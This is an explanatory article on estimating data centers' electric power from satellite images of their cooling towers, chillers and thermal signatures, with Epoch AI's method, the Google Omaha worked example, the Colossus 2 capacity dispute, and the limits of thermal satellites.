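# Estimating data-center electricity use from satellite thermal and cooling signatures

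## How does a data center's electricity turn into something a satellite can see?

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that run around the clock. The largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence models, and a single campus can use as much electricity as a city. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much as Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and its central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours. Public information about individual sites is patchy, so analysts often have to estimate a site's power use from outside. They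 can do this because nearly all the electricity leaves the site as heat, and most of the machinery that removes the heat is outdoors.

Several groups want estimates of data-center electricity use. Grid planners have to plan lines and power stations years ahead, but the forecasts they work with vary widely. Nine forecasts cited in Masanet (2026), *Estimating data center water use*, put American data centers' use in 2030 at anywhere from 235 to over 1,000 terawatt-hours. Investors want to know how much of an announced campus has been built. Climate accountants need electricity use to estimate emissions, and *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) had to use estimated power capacities and assumed loads. Proposals to limit AI computing by limiting electric power would also need some outside check. The Federation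 of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as one element in verifying future AI agreements.

### One megawatt, from the grid to the open air

One megawatt (MW), or a million joules per second, arrives at the data center on a high-voltage line. Transformers in the site's substation lower the voltage. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries and electronics that covers short outages, and travels through cables to the server racks. Every stage turns a little of the power into heat, and the amount depends on the site. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) assumes a 99% efficient power supply and a further 0.5% lost in distribution in its best-practice case, while Masanet uses a 10% loss for the whole chain in a worked example.

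Suppose 800 kilowatts (kW) of the megawatt reach the computers. Of the other 200 kW, roughly 120 to 160 go to cooling, 30 to 60 to electrical losses, and 10 to 40 to lighting and other uses, according to a rule of thumb in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*.

The racks turn the 800 kW into heat in a very small space. An Nvidia rack of 72 AI processors uses over 100 kW in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, while an ordinary server rack uses about 10 kW, according to Epoch AI. Air carries heat too poorly to cool such a dense rack, so modern AI sites pump liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips.

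Masanet's advice is to "follow the heat" through a chain of loops. The first loop takes heat out of the rack and passes it to a second loop, which carries water through the building. In many designs, a chiller (a large refrigerator) cools this second loop. A third loop carries the heat outdoors to a tower or a bank of fans, where outside air takes it away. Some designs leave out the chiller and the middle loop.

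The last step needs a great deal of air. A cubic foot of air (28.3 liters) that warms by 5.6°C carries off only about 180 joules, according to figures in *Thermosyphon Cooler Hybrid System for Water Savings* (Carter, Liu and colleagues, 2017), so removing one megawatt of heat takes about 157 cubic meters of air every second. The paper also puts the economical air speed through a cooling coil at about 3 meters per second. At that speed, each megawatt needs some 50 square meters of coil, and 100 MW needs about half a hectare. A larger temperature rise reduces the area, but the coils would still be large enough for a satellite to see.

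### The energy balance

A data center's heat output matches its electricity use because computers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat. Current warms the chip as it flows through resistance, and the stored charges that represent the result of a calculation hold a trivial amount of energy. DatacenterDynamics' *Combining heat and compute* quotes an estimate that less than 0.1% of the energy goes into anything but heat. A post on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, lists possible forms of that remainder, including light and current leaving in network cables, noise, and the energy of stored bits. These all become heat too, some of it a few kilometers away. Friction also turns the work done by fans and pumps into heat.

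So for a site in steady operation:

**Electricity in = sensible heat to air + latent heat in water vapor + heat in discharged or reused water + heat radiated from surfaces**

*Sensible heat* raises the temperature of the air, and data centers release enough of it to measure at street level. Air leaving the cooling units of four data centers near Phoenix was 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) hotter than the air around them, according to a Construction Dive report on a study of the sites. Neighborhoods downwind were up to 4°F warmer, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026).

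*Latent heat* is the energy that water absorbs when it evaporates, about 2.4 million joules per liter. The vapor carries this energy away without necessarily warming the air. Carter and colleagues describe a US government laboratory in Golden, Colorado, whose computers drew nearly 1 MW on average and whose cooling used about 7,600 cubic meters of water in a year. If every liter had evaporated, the vapor would have carried away about 0.6 MW. The true figure is lower because some of the water was drained to flush out minerals. The share of heat that leaves as vapor also varies with climate and design. Zhang and colleagues simulate evaporative systems in 57 cities and find that they use between 0.38 and 2.63 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. At the low end of that range, vapor can account for only about a quarter of the heat.

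*Heat in water* is usually a small share of the total, though at some sites it is the largest. A few data centers draw in river, lake or sea water and return it warmer. Others sell or reuse the heat. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes how the LUMI supercomputer in Finland feeds Kajaani's district heating network. The Colorado laboratory first uses its heat to warm offices and labs, then sends what is left to a dry cooler when the weather allows, and only the remainder to cooling towers, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *High-Performance Computing Data Center Cooling System Energy Efficiency*.

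A thermal camera in orbit directly records only the *radiated heat*, which is a tiny share of the heat a data center gives off. A surface near room temperature emits about 60 extra watts per square meter when it runs 10°C warmer. Over the half hectare of coils in the 100 MW case, that adds up to 0.3 MW, or 0.3% of the total.

Some sites fill tanks with chilled water at night and use it up in the afternoon, so the heat they release can lag the electricity they use by hours. If a site burns gas in its own turbines, the exhaust also adds heat that never passed through a server.

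### Capacity, draw and the other power terms

People often confuse the power a data center could use with the power it actually uses. The table sets out the terms for a hypothetical site with a capacity of 100 MW.

| Term | Meaning | At the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | All the electric power the site takes in, including cooling, losses and lighting | Up to 100 MW |
| IT power | The part that reaches servers, storage and network equipment | Up to 80 MW |
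| Power capacity | The most power the site is equipped to use | 100 MW |
| Peak PUE | Facility capacity divided by IT capacity | 100 / 80 = 1.25 |
| Power draw | The power in use at a given moment | 75 MW on a hot afternoon; 60 MW on average over the year |
| Electricity use | Power draw summed over time | 60 MW × 8,760 hours = 525,600 MWh a year |
| PUE (power usage effectiveness) | Facility energy divided by IT energy over a period | 525,600 / 438,000 = 1.2 |
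| Load factor | Average power draw divided by power capacity | 60 / 100 = 0.6 |

The 60 MW average is an illustrative assumption, and it is the hardest number for outside observers to get. If the owner switched off half the servers, the load factor would fall, but all the fans and transformers would still be in place.

PUE varies between operators. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the institute's database of large AI sites, cites an industry average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW and above, compared with 1.09 across Google's fleet in 2025. Zhang and colleagues think today's best liquid-cooled designs can reach 1.07 to 1.08. A facility running 50 MW of servers would draw 72 MW at the industry average and about 54 MW with one of those designs. Peak PUE tends to be slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest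 cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

Published figures also follow different conventions. Smith and colleagues use "power capacity" for the supply to IT equipment alone, so by their definition the example site has 80 MW. They use "grid interconnection capacity" for what the owner requests from the utility, which includes a design margin and might well exceed 100 MW. Masanet notes that two of the three standard ways of measuring PUE count some electrical losses as IT energy, which makes the same building look more efficient.

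### How the cooling equipment works and looks

A **cooling tower** sprays warm water from the top while a fan pulls outside air up through it. Part of the water evaporates and cools the rest, which goes back indoors. By Carter and colleagues' figures, a cubic foot of air carries about 865 joules of heat out of a tower, compared with 180 out of a dry unit, so towers need less space and less fan power. From above, towers look like a row of rectangular blocks, each with one or more large round fans. The towers at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, have two fans apiece, each 5.5 meters across. The chillers that often work with towers are usually indoors, out of sight.

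A **dry cooler** works like a car radiator, with fans that push air over coils full of warm liquid. It evaporates no water and has no compressor, so it can only cool the liquid to a few degrees above the outside air temperature. Masanet's rule of thumb for this gap is 5°C, so a system that supplies its racks with liquid at 45°C can run on dry coolers until the outside air reaches 40°C. On many summer days, dry coolers can't supply older equipment that needs cold water. Newer AI hardware tolerates much warmer liquid, up to 45°C for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, so dry coolers will probably become more common. Zhang and colleagues calculate that dry coolers alone could supply liquid at 49°C for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone they studied, and that evaporative systems could do the same at 33°C. From orbit, dry coolers look like long, flat banks of small fans.

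An **air-cooled chiller** has similar coils and fans, plus a compressor. The compressor makes the refrigerant hotter than the outside air, so the unit can deliver cold water even on a very hot day. The electricity the compressor uses becomes additional heat, which leaves through the same fans. From above, the chiller looks like a box about the shape of a shipping container, with a grid of small fans on top. At Abilene, rows of 24-fan chillers flank the buildings.

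An air-cooled chiller's compressor sits under its fans, so the chiller can be hard to distinguish from a dry cooler in overhead images. Epoch AI made a more serious mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it first took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some sites mix types, such as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans, though such a building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks get denser.

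### Two kinds of image

Most of this work uses **reflected-light images**, which are in effect photographs of sunlight reflected off the ground in visible and near-infrared wavelengths. Commercial images with 50-centimeter pixels are sharp enough to show data halls, cooling towers, substations and rows of generators. A 5.5-meter cooling-tower fan spans 11 of these pixels, but a one-meter chiller fan spans only two, which is too few to count fans reliably in a tight grid. Small chiller fans need pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 meters per pixel, show land clearing and new roofs but no equipment.

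An image of this kind shows the type of cooling installed and the number of units and fans, from which analysts can estimate power capacity with a statistical model. It does not show how fast the fans are turning, so the Federation of American Scientists treats such estimates as approximations of capacity and considers the imagery better suited to tracking construction than operations.

**Thermal images** record the infrared radiation that surfaces give off because they are warm, so they can be taken at night. Analysts convert the signal into a surface temperature after correcting for the surface material and the air between it and the satellite. Thermal images are much coarser than visible-light images. The sharpest commercial ones come from HotSat-2, which SatVu launched in March 2026, and have pixels down to 3.5 meters. Some public instruments have pixels around 100 meters across. One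 such pixel covers about a hectare, so it blends the hot coils of the 100 MW example with at least as much roof, gravel or parking lot.

A thermal image gives some evidence of how much power a data center is drawing when the image is taken, because busy coils stay warm and idle ones cool down. An ordinary photograph of the same machinery doesn't show this difference. The evidence is indirect because the camera records warm metal and roofing, while most of the heat leaves in moving air. Cooling towers are the hardest case. On a hot, dry afternoon, a tower can reject tens of megawatts of heat as vapor while its surfaces stay no warmer than the surrounding air.

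## How much power can be read from the size and number of cooling units?

Servers that can't shed their heat have to slow down or shut off, so a data center's owner installs enough cooling for all the equipment it plans to run. An outside analyst can therefore estimate the servers' power use from the cooling. If the units around a building can remove 100 MW of heat, the servers inside probably use a bit less than 100 MW at full load. SemiAnalysis also estimates capacity partly from satellite images, but it sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI publishes its method, so outsiders can follow it.

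### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's method has five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling. Permits and drone footage sometimes help where the satellite image is unclear.
2. Count the units, and the fans on each unit.
3. Measure the diameter of the fans and the ground area of the whole unit.
4. Estimate how much heat one unit can remove. Epoch AI uses a regression for this, a best-fit formula that it derived from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The formula for air-cooled chillers depends on the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate formula.
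5. Convert the result into electric power:

**IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead**

**Facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE. It is above 1 because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lights, and below the peak PUE because some of the facility's power runs the cooling equipment.

A hypothetical site with 60 air-cooled chillers that can each remove 1.65 MW of heat has 99 MW of cooling capacity. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the IT power is 90 MW. Epoch AI's default peak PUE for the biggest cloud companies (1.2) then gives 108 MW of facility power, and its default for everyone else (1.4) gives 126 MW. The second figure is 17% higher, though the machinery in the image is the same. Epoch AI expects air-cooled sites to have a higher peak PUE than sites that evaporate water, so the choice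 of PUE also depends on the type of cooling.

### Why fans say something about heat

The regression works because of a simple heat balance:

**Heat removed per second = mass of air per second × heat gained by each kilogram of air**

The mass of air passing through the fan each second is the air's density times the fan area times the air speed. In a dry cooler or an air-cooled chiller, the heat gained per kilogram of air is the rise in temperature times the specific heat of air. In a cooling tower, it also includes the heat carried by the added water vapor.

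A fan one meter across has an area of about 0.79 square meters, so at an air speed of 8 meters per second it moves about 6.3 cubic meters of air per second. Warming that much air by 10°C takes about 75 kW, and warming it by 15°C takes about 113 kW. A chiller with 24 such fans would release roughly 1.8 to 2.7 MW of heat. An analyst can get the number and size of the fans from the image but has to assume the air speed and the temperature rise.

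A cooling unit's visible features often indicate its capacity because manufacturers design similar machines in similar ways. In *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, Barth, Menberg and colleagues found that fan count was a usable guide to capacity across 527 models of air-cooled chiller. For 959 cooling towers, they used ground area, because a larger tower lets more air through and holds more of the porous material that the water trickles over.

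An air-cooled chiller's fans release heat from its compressor as well as heat from the building. In the case studies that Barth and colleagues collected, air-cooled systems delivered an average of 2.7 kWh of cooling for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that efficiency, the fans release about 1.4 MW for every megawatt the chiller removes from the building. Manufacturers rate chillers by the heat they remove from the building, so a regression on those ratings already allows for the difference. Anyone calculating the heat directly from air flow would have to subtract the compressor's share.

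### Fan speed, weather and spare units

A cooling unit's rating applies to one set of operating conditions, but the owner may run the unit under others. Epoch AI's specification data suggest that the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's researchers attributed this range to fan speed.

Outside temperature matters as well, especially for dry coolers. If liquid returns from the servers at 50°C, it is 15°C hotter than the air on a 35°C afternoon and 30°C hotter on a 20°C day. At the same fan speed, the cooler can remove about twice as much heat on the milder day. Newer AI hardware that tolerates warmer liquid also lets each fan remove more heat, so a formula based on older operating conditions would probably underestimate the capacity of such a site.

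Spare units cause errors in the other direction. Data centers need to keep running when a chiller fails, so owners install extra ones. If a site needs ten chillers on the hottest day and has twelve, a count will overstate the need by 20%. Counting only the running units may not fix this, because there is a good reason to run the spares too. A fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so twelve chillers with their fans at five-sixths speed move as much air as ten at full speed, and their fans use about 30% less electricity.

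Old equipment can also stay on site after its replacement arrives. In 2025, xAI added large cooling towers at Colossus 1, its first large data center in Memphis, while many air-cooled chillers were still there. By February 2026 it had disconnected or removed all the chillers, according to Epoch AI. An analyst who added up everything visible during the changeover would have counted some of the capacity twice.

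### Google Omaha, worked through

Epoch AI's published example is one building at Google's data center in Omaha. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

Epoch AI could check this figure because a permit document states the nominal water flow through the towers, 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers measure tower capacity in *cooling tower tons*. By convention, one ton corresponds to 3 gallons per minute and 4,396 watts:

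144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by only 0.6%, which is good evidence that the regression can reproduce the nominal rating of a large tower from its fans. It is weaker evidence about the heat the building produces, because the permit figure is a flow of water, and converting it to megawatts assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If it cooled by 15°F, the same flow would remove about 318 MW.

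The estimate also depends on which definition of a ton is used. An ordinary refrigeration ton is about 3,517 watts. The cooling tower ton is 25% larger because a tower that serves a chiller has to remove the compressor's heat as well as the building's. Barth and colleagues also assume 3 gallons per minute per ton, but they use 3.51 kW per ton because they want to estimate the cooling that buildings receive. With their ton, the Omaha towers could serve about 169 MW of heat from the building. This figure is more relevant if the towers work with chillers, and the larger figure, based on the cooling tower ton, is more relevant if they cool the water loop directly.

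The heat-balance estimate depends on how much heat each cubic meter of air is assumed to absorb. A 5.5-meter fan has an area of about 24 square meters. At an assumed air speed of 10 meters per second, each cubic meter would have to absorb about 63 kilojoules to reach the model's 15 MW per fan. That is possible if the air leaves warm and very humid. The figure from Carter and colleagues in the previous section, 865 joules per cubic foot, is only 31 kilojoules per cubic meter. With that figure and the same air speed, the same 14 fans would remove about 100 MW.

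Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists three operational buildings with 79 MW of IT power each, or 237 MW in total. The modeled cooling capacity of one building, 210.5 MW, is 2.7 times its listed IT power, far more than ordinary cooling overhead could explain. Google may have installed a lot of spare capacity, or Epoch AI may have based the 79 MW on evidence other than the towers' full rating. Either way, applying the two formulas to the 210.5 MW would give a much higher figure than the database entry's. The near-perfect match with the permit doesn't explain this gap, because the model and the permit both describe the towers.

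### How accurate is the model?

Epoch AI says it has not seen errors as large as a factor of two in practice. In the two cases where it had a true value for cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. At other sites, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of some other reference value.

Many of the reference values are themselves estimates. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, for example, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other IT equipment. It considers this more trustworthy than counting fans, which seems right because chip specifications require less guesswork. But the result is still the power the equipment could draw at full load rather than a meter reading.

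A bigger problem with the 77% to 118% range is that Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data, which reduced the largest error. The range therefore describes how well the model fits cases that helped shape it. An independent test would finalize the formulas first and then apply them to sites that Epoch AI had not yet looked at.

Epoch AI expects an individual estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true figure would then lie between 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five. The worst underestimate in the reference set was 77% of the true value, which is off by a factor of only 1.3, so Epoch AI expects about one estimate in five to be further off than anything in that set. The factor of 1.4 applies to IT power alone, so a wrong guess at the peak PUE would add to the error in facility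 power.

### Tests on city rooftops

Outside the AI industry, a small body of research examines air conditioning in cities, and Epoch AI acknowledges it as similar to its own work. In *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks*, Barth, Schüppler and colleagues (2023) trained software to find chillers and cooling towers in aerial photographs and estimate their capacity. They estimated a total of 18.6 MW in the center of Freiburg, Germany. The software found 87% of that capacity, and 77% of its detections were correct.

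The later Manhattan study is more useful because it compares estimates with known capacities. The researchers first fitted their formulas to product specifications, as Epoch AI did. They then tried them on two sets of installed machines:

| Test | Known capacity | Estimated capacity | Error in the total | Average error per unit, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 air-cooled chillers at a research campus in Karlsruhe, Germany | 14.9 MW | 16.0 MW | 7.7% too high | 18.5% |
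| 596 cooling towers in Manhattan | 2.3 GW | 2.8 GW | 23% too high | 48% |

Barth and colleagues obtained these results before correcting the formulas to fit the known capacities, so the results are a fairer test than Epoch AI's range. They suggest that chillers are much easier to estimate than towers. No estimate for a chiller above 400 kW was off by more than 25%. Estimates for towers above 16 MW were generally too high, which is a reason for caution about the 30 MW towers in Omaha. However, this bias may not apply to Epoch AI's tower formula, which is different and includes fan diameter.

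Miscounting caused little of the error. On test images, the software's total fan count for air-cooled units and its total ground area for towers with fans on top were both within 1% of the true values. Most of the error must therefore come from converting size into capacity. The photographs had pixels of 7 to 30 centimeters, so counting would be harder with ordinary satellite images.

In the Manhattan study, the typical uncertainty in cooling capacity fell from 51% for a single building to 33% for a city block and less than 2% for the whole of Manhattan. The researchers treated the error of each unit as independent, so overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out across some 16,000 machines of many makes and ages. Errors are unlikely to cancel out as well at a large data center, which may have a hundred copies of one chiller. If the formula overestimates that model's capacity by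 20%, the combined estimate for all hundred will also be 20% too high, whereas independent errors of 20% across a hundred unrelated machines would average out to about 2%.

Even an exact figure for cooling capacity doesn't show how much of that capacity is used. Manhattan's cooling units could deliver an estimated 10.6 GW, but they supplied only about 10 TWh of cooling in a year, equivalent to running at full power for about 940 hours, or 11% of the time. This estimate relies on running hours assumed from the type of building. Data centers have a much steadier load than offices, so the gap between capacity and use is smaller, but analysts still need another source for the load factor.

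### Mistaken and hidden equipment

All these error ranges assume that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At Fairwater, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. By the figures from Carter and colleagues, a given volume of air carries almost five times as much heat out of a tower as out of a dry unit. Dividing 1.5 GW by that ratio gives about 310 MW. This is only a rough indication, since the two kinds of unit have different fans and air speeds, but it shows that misidentifying the units can cause a larger error than any plausible miscount.

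Epoch AI could tell something was wrong because the result was so high. A 50% error might not have looked strange enough to check. The building type, permits and drone footage give some protection against such errors, but analysts in many countries won't have all of these.

Some towers are also easy to miss. The ones at Omaha have fans on top, but towers with fans at the side or bottom make up as much as 40% of the market, according to Barth and colleagues. Only a metal grid and perhaps some pipes are visible from above on these towers. The Manhattan software detected them, but less reliably than towers with visible fans.

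Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, because their cooling systems are hard to analyze from above. Satellite images can still help locate them. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found the site by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. A power estimate for such a site has to come from other evidence, such as backup generators, permits or chip counts.

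### The Colossus 2 dispute

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In its own study, the Federation accepts that images can't show the chips but defends using images for broad estimates of capacity. A broad estimate is sometimes enough, as in a public disagreement in early 2026.

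On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced on X that xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, was operational, calling it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors at full power, "even in winter conditions", and that it probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) reproduces both posts. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* puts the site's cooling capacity at only 350 MW.

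Musk's claim of 1 GW is almost three times Epoch AI's estimate of 350 MW. Doubling the estimate, the largest correction based on the product specifications, would bring it to only 700 MW. Winter also matters, because cold air lets the same coils remove more heat. If Musk had claimed 450 MW, the images could not have shown whether he was right, because that figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate.

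The cooling evidence indicated a limit on how much heat the site could remove at one time. It did not rule out that xAI had 550,000 processors in the building, since some could have been idle or all could have been running well below full power.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site's database entry, records how the cooling grew:

| Date | Cooling equipment | Estimated IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
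| September 8, 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW | None yet |
| January 13, 2026 | More chillers; one array of large air-cooled condensers almost complete and two under construction | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | First array running; second about half complete | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Enough for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |

On these figures, the prediction of 1 GW in May was fairly accurate. With a peak PUE of 1.2 or more, 946 MW of IT power in mid-June means at least 1.1 GW of facility power, so the site probably crossed 1 GW between April and mid-June. Epoch AI now expects the site to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027, ten months after the date Musk gave.

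SpaceX, whose AI business now owns the site, also described it in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. As Epoch AI quotes it, the filing lists a first cluster of about 110,000 processors with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 with over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers alone. At the first cluster's rate of about 1.9 kW per processor, 550,000 processors would need over 1 GW for servers, three times the cooling that Epoch AI saw in January. The filing is better evidence for the size of each cluster than for the dates, because Epoch AI matched the clusters to dates partly by looking at the cooling equipment. Later in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* reported that 550,000 processors were operating at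 Colossus 2.

SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reported an independent count of 119 chillers on August 22, 2025, and also put their capacity at roughly 200 MW. The filing also allows a rough check on the cooling model. Epoch AI adds 14% for other equipment to the first cluster's 210 MW of server power, which gives 239 MW of IT power. The chillers in the September image could cover about 84% of that, though xAI may have added more before the cluster started up in October. In June 2026, the cooling-based figure of 850 MW was about 90% of the filing-based figure.

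The estimate from the fan count was too low both times. Two comparisons at one site are too few to establish a bias, but an underestimate would be expected if the cooling ran hotter than its rated conditions or if some of it was temporary. Epoch AI thinks temporary units could play a part in the next expansion, where it expects permanent equipment to provide only about 1,390 MW of cooling and mobile coolers to provide the rest needed to support 1.5 GW of IT power.

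## Can thermal images measure the heat a data center gives off?

In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 chillers and no servers in operation. A thermal image can often show whether chillers like those are running, but estimating the heat they give off in megawatts is much harder, because an analyst has to convert the satellite's signal into a surface temperature and then that temperature into a flow of heat.

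### From radiation to surface temperature

A thermal camera measures *radiance*, the infrared power that reaches it from each patch of ground in a narrow band of wavelengths. A single formula converts radiance to temperature, but the analyst first has to correct for the air in the way and for the surface material, because real surfaces are not perfect emitters.

Water vapor absorbs some of the radiation on its way up and emits more, usually from colder air. A warm roof therefore looks cooler from orbit than it is, especially on a humid day. *Energy Mapping of Existing Building Stock in Cambridge using Energy Performance Certificates* (2024) maps surface temperatures from Landsat satellite images and corrects for humidity with a global weather dataset. The dataset's resolution is about 278 kilometers, too coarse to include the vapor from a row of cooling towers.

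The other correction depends on *emissivity*, the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that a real surface gives off at the same temperature. Water and most paints and plastics have an emissivity above 0.9. Bare metal can be below 0.3, and it also reflects the sky, which is much colder than the ground at these wavelengths. Suppose a bare metal roof with an emissivity of 0.3 is at 27°C, under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −13°C. The roof's emitted and reflected radiation would together make it look like a perfect emitter at about 1°C. A painted roof next door at the same temperature would look more than 20°C warmer.

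The Cambridge method takes emissivities from a map with 100-meter pixels and adjusts them for vegetation. NASA compiled that map from images taken between 2000 and 2008, so for a data center built later, it gives the emissivity of the ground before construction.

Temperature differences within one image are usually more reliable than the temperatures themselves. *HeatMat* (2026) compared a simulation of a Detroit district with a Landsat image from the same day and time. The warm and cool areas were in similar places, but the absolute temperatures differed. The paper attributes this to the Landsat image not being corrected for atmospheric effects and emissivity.

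Even a perfectly corrected pixel gives only one value for everything inside it. If 1,000 square meters of coils are 15°C warmer than the rest of a 100-meter pixel, they raise the pixel's temperature by about 1.5°C. Sunshine on a hectare of dark gravel could easily raise it by the same amount.

### Landsat and HotSat

Landsat 8 and 9 provide free thermal images of the whole world. SatVu's HotSat satellites take much sharper ones of sites that customers choose.

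| | Landsat 8 and 9 | HotSat-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal pixel | 100 m | Down to 3.5 m |
| Wavelength | About 11 micrometers | 4.5 to 5 micrometers by day, 3.7 to 5 at night |
| Coverage | Each satellite passes every 16 days | Scenes of about 16 square kilometers, on request |
| Standard product | Surface temperature | Relative brightness within one scene |
| Status | Long-running public program | In orbit since March 2026 |

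About 800 HotSat pixels fit into one Landsat pixel. A chiller the size of a shipping container covers two or three HotSat pixels, so HotSat can separate rows of chillers but not the one-meter fans on top. Because a single chiller is narrower than a pixel, its signal is still mixed with some from the ground around it.

HotSat works at shorter wavelengths than Landsat, in the *mid-wave infrared*. Sunlight contains some radiation at these wavelengths, and a shiny roof can reflect it into the camera, which is probably why the camera uses a narrower band by day. HotSat-2 crosses the equator at about noon and midnight, according to its *Satellite* entry in the World Meteorological Organization's database. The midnight images should be more useful for data centers, since roofs have had hours to lose the sun's heat.

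The sharper satellite doesn't necessarily measure temperature better. SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* page describes a product in which zero is the coldest pixel in the image and higher numbers are warmer. This scale is enough to compare two halls in one image, but comparing one hall on two dates is risky because a cold pond at the edge of the second image could shift the whole scale. The page lists a positional accuracy of 15 meters but no accuracy in degrees. According to Payload, a space-industry news outlet, SatVu's chief executive says the data are for sophisticated users who can apply their own processing.

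Landsat's product gives temperatures in degrees, but its accuracy over city roofs is hard to check. *Daily Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction in Landsat Cross-Track Areas* (2025) found no station measuring surface temperature in any of the three cities it studied, so it used weather stations that measure air temperature instead.

Clouds block the view of both kinds of satellite. Garrett reports in *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* that an experimental US satellite with 20-meter thermal pixels imaged five nuclear power plants for about two years and collected only 10 to 33 good clear-sky images. An image every few weeks can't show how a data center's power draw changes from hour to hour.

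SatVu wants to close this gap with more satellites. Its first, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and failed that December, according to ESA's *HotSat-1 Overview*. SSTL, which built HotSat-2, said the satellite was still being commissioned when its first images came out in May 2026, but the WMO entry listed it as operational by July 1. SatVu plans eight satellites in all and eventually aims for 20 revisits a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*.

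### The radiated share

The radiation from a surface rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Near 295 K (22°C), each extra degree adds:

**4 × emissivity × Stefan-Boltzmann constant × temperature³**

**4 × 0.95 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 295³ ≈ 5.5 watts per square meter**

The earlier figure of 0.3 MW for the 100 MW example site included only the coils. A more generous estimate would add roofs, pipes and equipment yards. If 50,000 square meters of surface are 5°C warmer than their surroundings, they radiate about 1.4 MW more than they would at the surrounding temperature, or 1.4% of the site's power.

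An analyst could scale up a small share if it were constant, but it varies with the weather. Suppose waste heat warms a roof from below at 100 watts per square meter. For each degree that the roof is warmer than its surroundings, it might lose 5 watts per square meter by radiation and, on a calm night, another 5 to the air. The roof would then settle at about 10°C above its surroundings. A breeze could raise the loss to the air from 5 to 20, and the roof would then be only 4°C warmer, with the same heat passing through it.

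Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in South Carolina, has measured how much wind matters on the lakes that some power stations use for cooling. Warm water rises in patches, so the surface temperature of a heated lake is uneven. In *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues tested whether water with a more uneven surface temperature was losing more heat. An advantage of this method is that the camera doesn't have to measure absolute temperature accurately.

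Researchers took 515 thermal images from a mast on a boat on the H. B. Robinson cooling lake, which received about 1,800 MW of waste heat. They calculated the actual heat loss from water temperature and weather readings nearby. The unevenness of temperature in the images explained 34% of the variation in heat loss without a wind correction and 79% with one. The figure was 59% at a second, windier lake, where breaking waves and the boat's wake probably caused additional errors.

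Few data centers have a cooling lake, and satellite pixels are probably too coarse to resolve the patches that Garrett and colleagues measured from six meters up. But the wind problem also applies to roofs and coils, and thermal images don't record wind speed. The nearest weather station may be at an airport, where the wind differs from the wind between two rows of chillers.

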